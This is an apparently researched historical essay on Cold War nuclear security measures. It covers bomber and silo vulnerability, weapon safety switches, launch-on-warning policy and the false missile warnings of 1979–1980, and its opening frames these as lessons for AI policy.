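# Cold War security measures that raised the risk of nuclear accident and escalation, and what they suggest for AI policy

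## Why could protecting nuclear forces make accidents more likely?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of nuclear weapons. They kept bombers and missiles ready to launch at short notice, hid how the weapons worked, and rushed new models into service. These security measures were meant to protect a force, a secret or a lead against an adversary. Some of the people who built and studied the weapons came to suspect that the same measures made it more likely that a weapon would explode by accident or that a war would start by mistake. Policies on artificial intelligence (AI) that put a lead over rivals ahead of safety checks now raise a similar suspicion.

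### The fear of a surprise attack

During the Cold War, each side relied on the threat of retaliation to keep the other from attacking. This required a *second-strike* capability, the ability to retaliate after a *first strike*, which is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear force. If a country's weapons could not survive a first strike, it could not retaliate with them, however many it owned. Bombers parked on a runway were easy to destroy, and so were missiles in their silos if the attacker's warheads were powerful or accurate enough.

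Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, worked out how easily a first strike might succeed once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles. Both were analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Their formula for the chance that one missile destroys one aircraft was:

P = 1 − (1/2)^((LR/CEP)²)

A half-megaton warhead could wreck a bomber in the open from up to 17,400 feet away, and half the missiles would land within three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet, of their aim point. Because the two distances were nearly equal, each missile had roughly an even chance of destroying a bomber at its aim point. About 150 missiles could destroy over 80 percent of the American strategic bombers, and arming them would take less than a third of the bombs that Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have in 1960. Better radars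 might give the bases three minutes' warning, which would leave almost no time to act.

The main remedy that Wohlstetter and Hoffman tested was an underground concrete shelter, which cut the lethal radius to about 3,600 feet. By the same formula, this lowers the missile's chance of success to about 3 percent. Shelters do not require anyone to decide faster. But the two analysts expected them to fail against very large bombs that aircraft could drop accurately, so shelters would have to be combined with other defences. The Navy's solution was missile submarines. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a Navy study that valued them for their "assurance of survival when deployed in small numbers".

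Leaving nuclear forces unprotected was also dangerous. If a country's nuclear weapons are only useful when fired first, it has a reason to fire early, and its opponent, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. Wohlstetter and Hoffman thought a vulnerable bomber force would make both countries "trigger happy". Protecting the weapons could therefore improve safety, because leaders who are sure their weapons will survive can wait and find out what is happening.

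Wohlstetter (1958) kept that argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* but added a qualification. He wrote that the United States was increasing alertness, dispersal and mobility to deter a deliberate attack, and that these measures raised the risk of an unintended war "to a smaller extent but still significantly". He called this "a very unpleasant interaction". He clearly thought the measures were worth the added risk, though he did not estimate how much they reduced the risk of deliberate attack or increased the risk of unintended war.

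He also argued that some ways of protecting a force carried less risk of accident than others. His example was the "fail-safe" rule for bombers, under which crews who took off on an uncertain warning turned back unless they received a definite order to go on. A bomber whose radio broke during a false alarm would therefore still come home. If crews had instead been told to fly on unless recalled, the same radio failure could have started a war.

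### Always and never

American leaders wanted their nuclear weapons to work every time a president ordered their use, and never to explode otherwise, whether through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. *Always/Never*, a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers much of the non-nuclear hardware in American weapons, is named after these two demands.

The switch between a nuclear bomb's power supply and its detonators shows why readiness and safety can conflict. It must close quickly in war but stay open in a crash. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) reports that in the 1950s most safety switches were driven by small electric motors, which ran on the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply. This made arming simple for the crew, but a fire that burned the insulation off a cable could send the same 28 volts to the motor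 and close the switch.

Adding a second switch does not remove the conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that one switch fails to close in 1 of 100 wartime uses and closes wrongly in 1 of 1,000 crashes, and that two switches fail independently.

| Arrangement | Fails to close when ordered | Closes in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two side by side, either one enough | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
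| Two in a row, both needed | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Two switches in parallel make a weapon more likely to detonate when it should, but also more likely to detonate when it shouldn't. Two switches in series make both less likely. Engineers can improve reliability and safety together by building better switches, but with switches of any given quality they still have to trade one for the other. In the extreme case, Plummer and Greenwood point out, a barrier that lets no energy through makes a bomb perfectly safe, but the result "is not a functional weapon".

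This choice largely did not arise with the earliest bombs. Crews kept the capsule of nuclear material separate and inserted it only when preparing for a strike, so a crash before then could set off the ordinary explosive but not a nuclear explosion. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's history by an engineer who worked on the subject for three decades, calls this control absolute rather than a matter of probability, leaving aside deliberate misuse. Inserting the capsule took time, which the armed services accepted while they expected long warning of an attack. As fear of a sudden first strike grew, inserting it on the way to the target came to seem impractical. From the mid-1950s, designers sealed the nuclear material inside the explosive at the factory, which also made better use of scarce material.

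After that, safety depended on keeping the probability of a detonation low enough, and Stevens gives the targets. In the early 1950s a committee had decided to allow no more than 1 dud in 100 wartime uses. For accidents, the maximum allowed chance of a nuclear detonation ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 for the first sealed weapons. The later standard was 1 in a million for each exposure to an accident, and it counted anything above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT as a nuclear detonation.

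The problem extended beyond hardware to the orders that American commanders worked under. They had to be able to strike at any moment, even after a devastating attack, and never have a serious accident or an unauthorised launch. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan (1993) concluded that the commanders "have been asked to do the impossible" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). He thought the military had done better than anyone should have expected.

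### Safety, security and control

Three words that sound alike have separate meanings in this field. The definitions most useful here come from the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell. *Safety* means preventing unintended nuclear detonations and the release of radioactive material. *Security* means keeping unauthorised people from getting physical access to a weapon. *Control* means preventing unauthorised use. (The panel's "security" is therefore much narrower than the "security" in "security measure", which takes in anything that protects a force against an adversary.)

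The panel added that measures for any one of the three affect the other two, sometimes for the better. Storing a bomb without its nuclear capsule, for example, makes it safer in a fire and less useful to a thief. But spreading bombs over more bases makes them harder to destroy in one attack while leaving more places to guard. A permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed without authorization, strengthens control, but it also prevents a crew with valid orders and no code from firing. Stevens reprints a Sandia briefing chart of this tradeoff, in which the peacetime goals are to improve safety, security and control, and the wartime goals are to cut reaction time and operational constraints.

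*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) quotes a similar finding by Bruce Blair, who studied American and Soviet command systems. Blair found that measures to allow quick, deliberate use of nuclear weapons conflicted with measures to prevent mistaken use, most severely in a crisis. Most of the detailed evidence for such claims is American. Borrie also quotes an expert who describes information on other nuclear states as "rather scarce and fragmented".

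### Accidents and mistaken wars

Getting the balance wrong could lead to two different harms. A *nuclear accident* is an unintended event involving a weapon, such as a crash, a fire, the spread of plutonium or a nuclear explosion. *Inadvertent escalation* is a step towards nuclear war that leaders did not intend or took because of false information. The official American definition of an accident, which Plummer and Greenwood reproduce, covers both, since it includes contamination and theft as well as an unauthorised launch that might start a war. Using that definition, they count 32 accidents with American weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but two scattered nuclear material widely.

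These harms have different remedies. A better switch may stop a burning bomb from exploding, but it does nothing about a false radar report of incoming missiles. Wohlstetter had already sorted the causes into mechanical and electronic failures, aberrant behavior by individuals, and governments' misreading of ambiguous signals. One harm can still lead to another, because a nuclear explosion on an air base during a crisis, whatever its cause, might look like the start of an attack.

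### Two theories of dangerous technology

How safe can careful people make a hazardous technology? Sagan set two schools of thought against each other.

*Normal accident theory* comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied nuclear power plants and other hazardous systems. Single parts fail all the time, and usually it does not matter. But in a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot make sense of as they happen. Whether this ends in disaster depends on *tight coupling*, which means that one failure spreads to the next part before people can step in. Perrow, quoted by Borrie, describes it as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A missile force that must launch before enemy warheads land is tightly coupled to its radars, because the crews have only minutes to discover that a radar is wrong. Perrow expected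 a serious accident sooner or later in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, and he called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

Proponents of *high reliability theory* hold that a well-run organisation can make up for human weaknesses by putting safety first, duplicating critical parts, drilling its staff, letting people on the spot respond to surprises, and learning from its errors. Perrow's side replies that safety competes with other goals, and that duplicate parts make a system harder to understand and encourage people to take more risks with it. Staff cannot rehearse an event that nobody has imagined, and organisations that fear blame report their accidents badly and learn little from them. Perrow's side also sees a conflict over who should make decisions, since complex problems require people on the spot to improvise,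 while tight coupling requires them to obey a central authority quickly. Both schools accept that care helps, but they disagree about whether it can be enough. Sagan later tested both theories against the American nuclear record.

A safeguard can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent, as happened at Fermi 1, a civilian reactor in Michigan. Liquid sodium flowed up through the core to cool it. Below the core, six cone-shaped guides steered the sodium and would also spread out molten fuel if the core ever melted, so that it could not gather into a critical mass. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains that the designers covered the guides with thin liners of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point, to protect them from the heat of that fuel. Two of the liners came loose, and the sodium carried them upwards. On 5 October 1966, radiation alarms went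 off with the reactor at about 30 percent of full power. The loose metal had blocked 97 percent of the coolant to two fuel assemblies, according to the engineer Nick Touran (2022), and both had partly melted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* adds that the designers had installed the liners in case the reactor lost all its coolant, which later turned out to be impossible.

One reactor cannot show how often this happens. But a single cause can defeat several duplicated safeguards at once, a weakness that Sagan's conference abstract *Limits of safety* calls hidden common-mode failure. The chance of both switches in a row failing was one in a million only because they failed independently. If one crash in 10,000 starts a fire that closes both, the true figure is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse, and testing the switches separately will not reveal the problem. Plummer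 and Greenwood report that later bombs generally used two safety devices with different mechanisms because of this weakness.

Sagan later extended the argument to nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warning that adding more guards could backfire. Bunn fairly replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments show the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no benefit. Likewise, a protection for nuclear forces may still be worthwhile even if it can introduce a new way to fail, so each one should be examined individually. Three deserve the closest look.

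### Readiness, secrecy and haste

*Readiness* was the most direct answer to the fear of surprise attack. Bombers that could take off within minutes were harder to destroy on the ground, but they required weapons close at hand and quick decisions by leaders. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American long-range bombers, planned to have 157 aircraft with 174 weapons on alert by 7 January 1958. Its commander complained that a thirty-minute alert overseas would achieve little if he had to wait two hours for a decision to launch. Later preparations to launch on warning of an attack left leaders even less time to decide.

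*Secrecy* kept an enemy from learning where weapons were, how they worked and how to defeat them. It also kept that knowledge from people at home who might have found a mistake. The physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had worked on military analysis during the war, argued in a 1956 book that outsiders could safely assume no secret invention would upset their calculations. A few pages later he doubted that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile. It could, and as Wohlstetter observed, that one secret fact undid much of Blackett's case that the nuclear balance was stable. Secrecy still limits historians, because Stevens wrote his account in two versions and the more detailed one is classified.

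*Haste* came from the fear of falling behind. A late weapon might leave a gap for the other side to exploit, but delivering it sooner might mean less testing. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory were under pressure to meet a timetable called the Directive Schedule, which was based on a stockpile plan that the president personally approved each year. They treated the schedule's delivery dates as absolute, and Stevens knew of none that they had missed.

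## Why did the superpowers prepare to launch on warning?

*Launch on warning* was the most extreme form of readiness. It means firing missiles before enemy warheads land, in response to *tactical warning*, which is evidence from satellites or radar that an attack is already on its way. "Launch under attack" often means the same thing, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War. Launch on warning was attractive because an enemy cannot destroy a missile in its silo once it has left. But a president might then have to start a nuclear war within minutes, relying on readings from distant instruments.

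### Thirty minutes

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the American missile fields. Blair (2019), a former launch officer for Minuteman ICBMs, described how the United States would use that time in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rising missiles |
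| 4 | Warning crews must report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and bring advisers into a conference call |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives the order and an identifying code, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
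| 20 to 22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Minuteman missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for the US Congress, satellites can count the launches almost at once and, a few minutes later, roughly indicate whether the missiles are heading only for the middle of the country. Radars detect the attack later but can predict which missile fields and cities it will hit. Early in the attack, the president could not learn which targets the enemy had chosen to spare, although that might be the best clue to what the enemy wanted.

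Estimates differ on how much of the half hour the president would have to decide. Congressional Research Service (2024) analysts put it at less than 10 minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Blair's timetable is consistent with both. It gives the president seven minutes to deliberate, but only two if the president waits until minute 15 for the radars to confirm the attack.

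It was also hard to save time after the president's decision. In *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a RAND report, Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975) estimated that with modified procedures Minuteman missiles could reach a safe height about seven minutes after the decision, so the president would have to decide by about minute 23. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas allowed 11 minutes for the launch crews and another four to decode messages and pass on the command, which moved the deadline to minute 15. Their study is among the declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group. Blair told the Archive that the analysts were mistaken and that launching took three minutes at most.

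All of these figures assume that the attack comes from Russian territory. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a missile from a submarine near the American coast could hit Washington 5 to 10 minutes after launch, and targets in the middle of the country after 8 to 15. In Blair's timetable, officers might still be trying to reach the president when the first warhead landed on the capital. The submarine missiles of that period were not accurate enough to be the main threat to silos, but they could destroy the command posts and radio links that would carry the launch order.

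Pentagon analysts studied this case in 1981. They found that the command system would come under attack only 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface of the water. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. They rated the chance of a successful launch under attack as "extremely low". By then, launch under attack had been an option in the American war plan for nearly two years.

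### From a briefing to a war plan

Jerome Wiesner, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the idea to President Eisenhower on 3 June 1959. He said that if sensors could detect Soviet missiles as they took off, the United States would have time to ready its own "so that they can be fired before they are destroyed".

Doubts appeared within about a year. In July 1960 planners at the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, considered a new radar network that would give fifteen minutes' warning of a missile attack. Bombers could take off on such a warning because commanders could call them back, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile. The planners questioned whether the United States would ever launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's report alone, and they thought it essential to avoid a launch on a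 false warning. Burr (2001) points out in *Launch on Warning* that they wanted a dependable way to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil.

The views of Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, are harder to determine. In November 1961 he assured a senator that fifteen minutes was enough time to assess a warning, consult the president and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. Burr wonders whether this was practical, since the Atlas missiles of the time could not launch quickly unless crews had already fuelled them. Yet when General Bernard Schriever argued for warning satellites on the grounds that they would make launch on warning possible, McNamara was "furious", according to a witness. He reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, "even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman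 ICBMs". With that many missiles, enough would survive an attack for the United States to retaliate without launching on warning. The quotation depends on one man's later recollection, but McNamara did reject the satellites in August 1962, partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important.

The United States developed the technology for launch on warning anyway. Minuteman missiles used solid fuel, so crews did not have to fuel them before launch. In October 1962 the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that the first twenty missiles, once on normal alert, could all be launched in thirty seconds. By 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command considered "fire on warning" the best military answer to one kind of submarine attack, but "politically unacceptable" for the time being. Early-warning satellites went into service in the early 1970s and lengthened the warning of an ICBM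 attack from fifteen minutes to nearly thirty. Blair recalled practising launch on warning "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974.

Official policy was more cautious than the training. In 1972 President Nixon, quoted by Builder and colleagues, rejected "sole reliance" on launch on warning because it would force Americans "to live at the edge of a precipice". According to a 1978 Pentagon study, a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". A later review recommended launch under attack only as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, not as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. On 1 October 1979 the option entered the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan. It covered only Minuteman missiles at first, but planners added bombers and submarine-launched missiles during the 1980s.

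That autumn William Odom, an Army officer on President Carter's White House staff, wrote a memorandum urging that the option be withdrawn. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish whether Soviet missiles were heading for the American silos. He also objected to the targets, since many of the American missiles would strike Soviet silos that had already fired. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first could destroy the American warheads arriving in the second. The National Security Archive thinks the memorandum probably went no further than Odom's superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski.

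President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 deliberately left unclear whether the United States would launch on warning. The country would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it might respond. The directive did require the United States to be ready to launch its bombers on warning, since it could recall them. The planners of 1960 had drawn the same distinction. According to the National Security Archive, the directive apparently ruled out launching ICBMs on warning but kept the launch-under-attack option in the war plan.

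### What the Soviet Union did

Historians know much less about Soviet practice. No definitive document on the role of launch on warning in Soviet policy has emerged. The available evidence suggests that around 1970 Soviet planners were considering striking first, launching on warning, or retaliating after absorbing an attack. They doubted that a first strike could work, because American forces were too widely dispersed. They also considered their own early-warning systems too poor to justify a quick launch.

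Soviet officials sometimes spoke to Americans about launching on warning. In about 1969, Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, told the White House official Helmut Sonnenfeldt that neither side would wait if it received warning, and that each "would simply empty out its silos". Sonnenfeldt questioned whether this was existing doctrine. In 1970 the chief Soviet arms negotiator also said that new warning systems would let governments launch before an attack landed.

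Intelligence from the Carter years seemed to support them. According to the State Department, as much as 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes from a normal state of readiness. But the ability to launch quickly does not prove a plan to launch on warning, because a force designed to absorb an attack and then retaliate would also need to fire quickly. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives a similar figure of two and a half to three minutes for missiles that had already withstood a nuclear strike.

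Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union adopted a launch-on-warning posture. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved, and that Russia inherited it. Podvig concluded in 2019 that the Soviet Union had no such posture. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union managed without a posture that the United States adopted.

### Would anyone attack empty silos?

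Supporters of launch on warning thought it would prevent a war. A first strike on American silos would aim to destroy the missiles inside. If those missiles might be gone before the warheads arrived, the attacker would risk using up weapons and inviting retaliation for little gain. Harold Brown, a former secretary of the Air Force, argued in 1970 that an ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make such an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. He admitted that it was not a "sure tactic" and did not endorse it as a doctrine. Later, as Carter's secretary of defense, he supported putting launch under attack into the war plan.

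The physicist Richard Garwin, who opposed many new nuclear weapons, defended keeping the option to launch on warning in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987). He called it a "last ditch capability", valuable if submarines unexpectedly became vulnerable or Soviet missiles proved more accurate than anyone had thought. He hoped the Soviet Union had it too, because a Soviet leader who could still retaliate after seeing American missiles take off would have less reason to fire first. But he said nobody should plan to rely on it, and that forces that could survive an attack would be better.

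In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran official known for his hard line on the Soviet Union, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in "a time of intense crisis", although he conceded that vulnerable missiles might force the United States into it. In a crisis, leaders would be more inclined to believe a false report, and each side would have more reason to worry about the other's alert forces. Wayne Smith, an analyst at the National Security Council, also thought the option could raise the risk of war by encouraging either side to act hastily.

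Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, told a White House meeting in 1975 that the posture was "accident prone". Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, answered that command arrangements could ensure that nobody launched without presidential authority. Such arrangements address unauthorised launch, but they do not help if a false warning deceives the president into giving a valid order. The physicist Frank von Hippel had to make the same distinction almost fifty years later, when a critic described protections against unauthorised launch. He replied in *The Author Responds* (von Hippel 2024) that his concern was an "authorized but mistaken launch".

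Analysts differed on how likely a convincing false warning was. In 1969 a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, reported that half of the initial alerts from one type of long-range radar were false, while the new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of simultaneous, matching false alarms from two different warning systems "infinitesimal". This is true only if the systems fail independently, and the same assumption was the weakness in the case of the two bomb switches. Different sensors may send their reports through the same computers and people, and the false warning of November 1979 began with an exercise tape in a warning computer. Orders can also go wrong. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

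Some officials hoped to deter an attack without increasing the risk of a mistaken launch by leaving the Soviet Union unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. Builder and colleagues wanted the United States to develop the ability to launch quickly without announcing a policy of using it, and they did not think saving the ICBMs was worth committing to such a policy. This works in principle, because deterrence depends on what the enemy believes and a mistaken launch depends on what the president does, but the two are difficult to separate in practice. To make the threat believable, the United States had to keep its missiles ready, drill its crews and prepare a procedure that gave the president only minutes to decide, all of which would still be in place during a false warning.

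The bluff could also affect the other side's behaviour. The Federation of American Scientists' *De-MIRVing Submarines Cuts the Nuclear Gordian Knot* (1998) warned that American plans for quick strikes on Russian forces and command posts encouraged Russia to set its own decaying forces to fire on warning. Garwin, who saw this danger too, thought the worst case was for both sides to have accurate missiles and no other means of retaliation, which would leave each on a "hair trigger". He therefore defended launch under attack only if a country also had other forces that did not need it.

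### Why silos and submarines did not remove the pressure

Hardened silos were one way to survive an attack without having to act quickly. Early Minuteman silos could withstand 100 to 300 pounds per square inch, and engineers later raised this to around 2,000. But a silo cannot move, and Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate. The formula Wohlstetter and Hoffman used for bombers shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 1,500 feet. The table applies the formula to three accuracy values from the range of estimates Builder and colleagues reported for then-current and future Soviet missiles, and assumes one working warhead is aimed at each of 1,000 silos.

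| Half the warheads land within | Chance that a silo survives | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 feet | 96% | about 960 |
| 1,500 feet | 50% | 500 |
| 600 feet | 1% | about 13 |

Aiming several warheads at each silo gives the attacker only a limited advantage, because the first explosion can wreck the warheads that follow. Builder and colleagues reported general agreement that three warheads could not arrive at the same silo in a single wave without seriously interfering with one another. But a single warhead is enough if it is sufficiently accurate, and extra concrete then makes little difference. McNamara's reason for doing without early warning would therefore hold only until missiles became that accurate.

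Submarines were a much better solution because they could hide at sea and retaliate hours or days later, so their survival did not depend on a quick decision. Garwin thought the vulnerability of the silos mattered far less than the people publicizing it claimed, because no rational Soviet leader would attack the Minuteman missiles while American submarines could still destroy the Soviet Union.

Submarines did not displace launch on warning, partly because ICBMs were also meant to destroy Soviet weapons before they could be used. In the early 1960s the Air Force assigned Minuteman to some 600 "time-urgent" targets of this kind, mainly bomber bases and missile sites. Planners wanted fast, accurate missiles for these targets, and submarine-launched missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy silos. Submarines could guarantee retaliation, but not the rapid attack in the war plan. Launch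 on warning was also poorly suited to destroying weapons before their use, since after a Soviet first strike many of the most urgent targets would be the empty silos that Odom complained about.

Another reason was the fear of depending on one kind of force. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of no technology that would expose missile submarines, but it could not rule out a surprise. It studied 11 ways of basing a new missile, the MX, and found five that looked feasible, all with serious drawbacks. Small submarines would be very likely to survive an attack but probably not available before 1990. The Carter administration preferred to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in the western desert, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter. If the Soviet Union kept adding warheads, the United States might need 8,250 shelters and 350 missiles by 1990. Launching under attack from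 existing silos would cost about half as much as the original shelter plan and require no construction on that scale.

Nevada and Utah rejected the shelters, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*. The Pentagon eventually put 50 MX missiles in Minuteman silos, which left them as exposed as the missiles they replaced. The "interim" launch-under-attack posture remained in place after the Cold War ended and the MX was retired.

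### Taking missiles off alert

*De-alerting* means changing missiles or procedures so that nobody can launch within minutes, which would give leaders time to discover a mistake. During his 2000 campaign, George W. Bush called the capability for a quick launch an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" and said that the United States should take as many weapons as possible off high alert. As president, he left the posture as it was. Burr notes that defence legislation since 1996 had barred the executive branch from de-alerting the missiles on its own. Barack Obama called for nuclear planning to rely less on launch under attack, but he did not end it either. The National Security Archive suggests that both presidents may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

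Proposals for change continued outside government. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) recommended taking the ICBMs off alert and eliminating launch-on-warning options. Blair's *Loose cannons* (2020) proposed ending both launch on warning and the first use of nuclear weapons, and building a command system that could survive an attack. Such a system matters because a president who expects to lose contact with the forces has a reason to hurry even if the submarines are safe. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses made a more modest proposal, giving the president more time to decide through more resilient sensors and better tools for presenting information. They considered an attack on the national leadership the most worrying case.

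In 2023 Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp argued against the posture in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. They recalled that one night in January 1984, a computer fault indicated that a Minuteman missile was about to launch itself, and security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid. They asked whether anyone could guarantee that Russian missiles would never launch themselves. If one did, the warning would be correct even though Russia had not decided to attack. A reply, War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, applied Brown's 1970 argument to a new crisis. It argued that Russia might depend more on nuclear weapons after its poor performance in Ukraine, and that keeping American missiles on alert would both protect them and discourage a first strike.

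The United States has kept the option to launch on warning. In October 2024, von Hippel described a launch-on-warning posture that gave the president less than 10 minutes to decide. Russia's position is less certain. The National Security Archive thought President Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggested that Russia plans to counter-strike on warning, but such public statements cannot show how its forces would behave.

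China is moving closer to the American posture. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", its term for a launch before enemy warheads explode. According to Erickson's summary (2025), Chinese systems can detect an ICBM launch within 90 seconds and issue an alert in three to four minutes. The Pentagon also assessed that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles "very likely" intended for this purpose (Breaking Defense, *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable*, 2025). In December 2024 China launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, which the Heritage Foundation sees as a sign that it could do the same from its silos. These are American assessments of a secretive force, and they are better evidence of what China can do than of what its leaders have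 decided. China had a little over 600 warheads at the end of 2024, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

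## How close did false warnings come to causing a war?

A president who launches missiles on warning relies on the warning being true. The American and Soviet systems both gave *false warnings*, or reports of attacks that were not happening. The best-documented cases fall between 1979 and 1983, just after launch under attack entered the American war plan. None led to a launch. American officials credited the people who checked the warnings, while critics thought luck and a lack of political tension had helped.

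### Two kinds of sensor and three levels of conference

The American satellites detected missiles by their heat and the radars by radio echoes, so something that fooled one kind of sensor was unlikely to fool the other. In October 1960, before the satellites existed, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the system, called the pairing of sensors "fundamental and critical" to its design.

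Four command posts used the data. The main one belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation headquartered inside a mountain in Colorado. The others were at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, at the Pentagon, and at the Pentagon's backup site in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed on the results. Officers at the other posts could therefore compare two displays, one fed directly by sensors and one fed through NORAD.

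When something looked like a missile, the duty officers at the four posts held a *missile display conference* by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a *threat assessment conference*, which brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started the first measures to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted how often each had happened.

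| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about seven routine conferences a day and discussed a possible threat nearly twice a week. Many natural events give off heat that resembles a rocket's. The always/never problem applied here too, since less sensitive satellites would have raised fewer false alarms but might have missed a real launch.

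Two of the four threat assessments began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, two days after the launch-under-attack option entered the war plan, a radar on the West Coast mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a submarine missile. William Odom, the White House officer who opposed launch under attack, was on the call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system and to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed.

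In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during a training exercise. One missile's predicted impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that Strategic Air Command changed its readiness and that the president's emergency command plane began to roll. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once NORAD established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

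The other two threat assessments, in November 1979 and June 1980, began inside NORAD's own computers.

### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated attack somehow appeared on the regular warning display, and also at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the pattern was unmistakably that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, which is what the software was meant to imitate.

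Defense Secretary Brown described what happened next in a memorandum to Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the picture did not match the data coming directly from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 submarine missiles. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and the participants judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to reach that judgment.

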